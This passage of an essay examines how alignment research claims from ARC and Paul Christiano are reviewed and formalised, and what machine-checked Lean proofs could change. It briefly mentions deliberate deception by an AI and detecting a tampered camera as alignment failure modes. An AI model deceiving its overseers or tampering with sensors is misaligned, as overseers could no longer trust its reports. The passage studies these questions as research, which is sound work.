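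Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the reasons for disagreement. The most common, at 23 per cent, was a difference in empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21 per cent came from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6 per cent both found the text confusing. Clearer writing could remove many of the misreadings. Stating a claim as an explicit conditional could turn a difference in expectations into an assumption that somebody can test, but neither change would settle disagreements about how much a problem matters.

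Evidence about formal and informal review in alignment is mostly anecdotal. In one case, the experiment on rare events passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, but a reader still asked Matolcsi about it as though it supported ARC's approach. He had to explain that the main result counted against that approach. Reviewers can judge whether an experiment supports a paper's own conclusions, but nobody asks them whether the result helps a larger plan that appears mostly in blog posts.

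Forum comments can address the larger plan, and they work quickly. The ARC researcher's concession about empirical regularities came out of a comment thread. But comments often improve a claim's wording without testing the claim. When Christiano published *My research methodology*, two readers objected to his description of deliberate deception by an AI as an extreme and somewhat strange failure. He still thought the phrase was fine, but replaced it with one he described as "somewhat less contentful but hopefully clearer". The new wording was less likely to mislead readers, but it also gave them less to refute.

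Most reduction claims are hard to check, so a person's mistaken judgement can let errors through. By contrast, Anthropic regards its automated work on known alignment failures as comparatively safe, partly because a benchmark tests whether a fix works.

### In defence of informal claims

One could answer that alignment is a young field and that precision comes later. Christiano compares his failure stories to early work in modern cryptography, where researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an encrypted message reveals nothing useful about its contents. The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs also worked with intuitive ideas of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them.

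Christiano grants that theorists usually leave this stage quickly. He thinks this is partly a matter of taste, since academics avoid work that is hard to formalise and choose problems they expect to solve. He also admits that his statement of the alignment problem is "incredibly imprecise", though he believes there is a precise problem underneath. One difference that seems permanent is that a theorist can write down every vertex and edge of a difficult graph, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world.

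ARC's history gives his comparison some support. Its researchers began with a story about a diamond and a camera, and within a few years they had a nearly formal statement about estimators. Work on that statement produced algorithms that beat sampling on some kinds of network. But ARC made only the subproblem precise. There is still no conjecture for the step from good explanations back to the original problem of detecting a tampered camera.

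Becoming precise too early is also risky. A definition attracts work because progress on it is visible, whether or not it captures the original problem. Matolcsi worried about this when ARC turned to small networks that do algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Explaining these networks is at least possible in principle, but the tasks avoid the questions about real data that he thought most likely to make the plan fail. Christiano considers the order reasonable, because a method that fails on simple tasks would probably fail on the rest. Both could be right, in which case failure on these tasks would be much stronger evidence about real data than success.

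An informal claim can still be specific about its parts and its gaps when it is first proposed. Winer's list is informal, and he cannot define "mechanistic", but he names each ingredient and admits where ARC has no example or conjecture, so readers know where to look for problems.

### What cheap machine-checked proof changes

AI systems now find long proofs and write them in Lean. Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, but people have to confirm that the statement it proves is the theorem they wanted. For a famous conjecture this is easy, because mathematicians agreed long ago on what it means.

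For ARC, most of the work is stating the claim correctly. Its central belief, the matching sampling principle, is that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator which, given a short explanation, does at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. In ARC's first formal version, the explanation could simply contain the right answer for the estimator to copy, and a computer would have verified the theorem despite this loophole.

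ARC noticed this and changed the statement. The estimator now has to answer randomly chosen questions about the network, so a single stored answer no longer helps. But sampling meets the limits on time and error on average. Only the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic rules out sampling, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Without that requirement, Lean could check the rest, but the theorem would be nearly worthless.

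Easily produced proofs can still help people find better definitions. ARC could propose a definition of "mechanistic" and have an AI system search for a proof that satisfies the formal statement but defeats its purpose. The search would probably find loopholes like the stored answer quickly, and each one would show what the definition had missed. Alignment researchers would then get some of the benefit that cryptographers get from public attacks, because a degenerate proof is as hard to dispute as a forged signature.

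Machine checking would also remove almost all faulty proof steps. A complete Lean version of the prover-estimator debate theorem would have exposed its faulty step, but it would not have exposed a mistaken assumption about human judges. As theorems become easier to prove, more of the remaining risk will lie in such assumptions and in the choice of which statements to prove. Judging by their scores on TASTE, AI systems are much less help with either of these.

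Provers are least useful for claims that nobody has managed to state. A prover could settle a conjecture about anomaly detection, perhaps within days, but Winer wrote that he could not "even begin to articulate" how the method would work.
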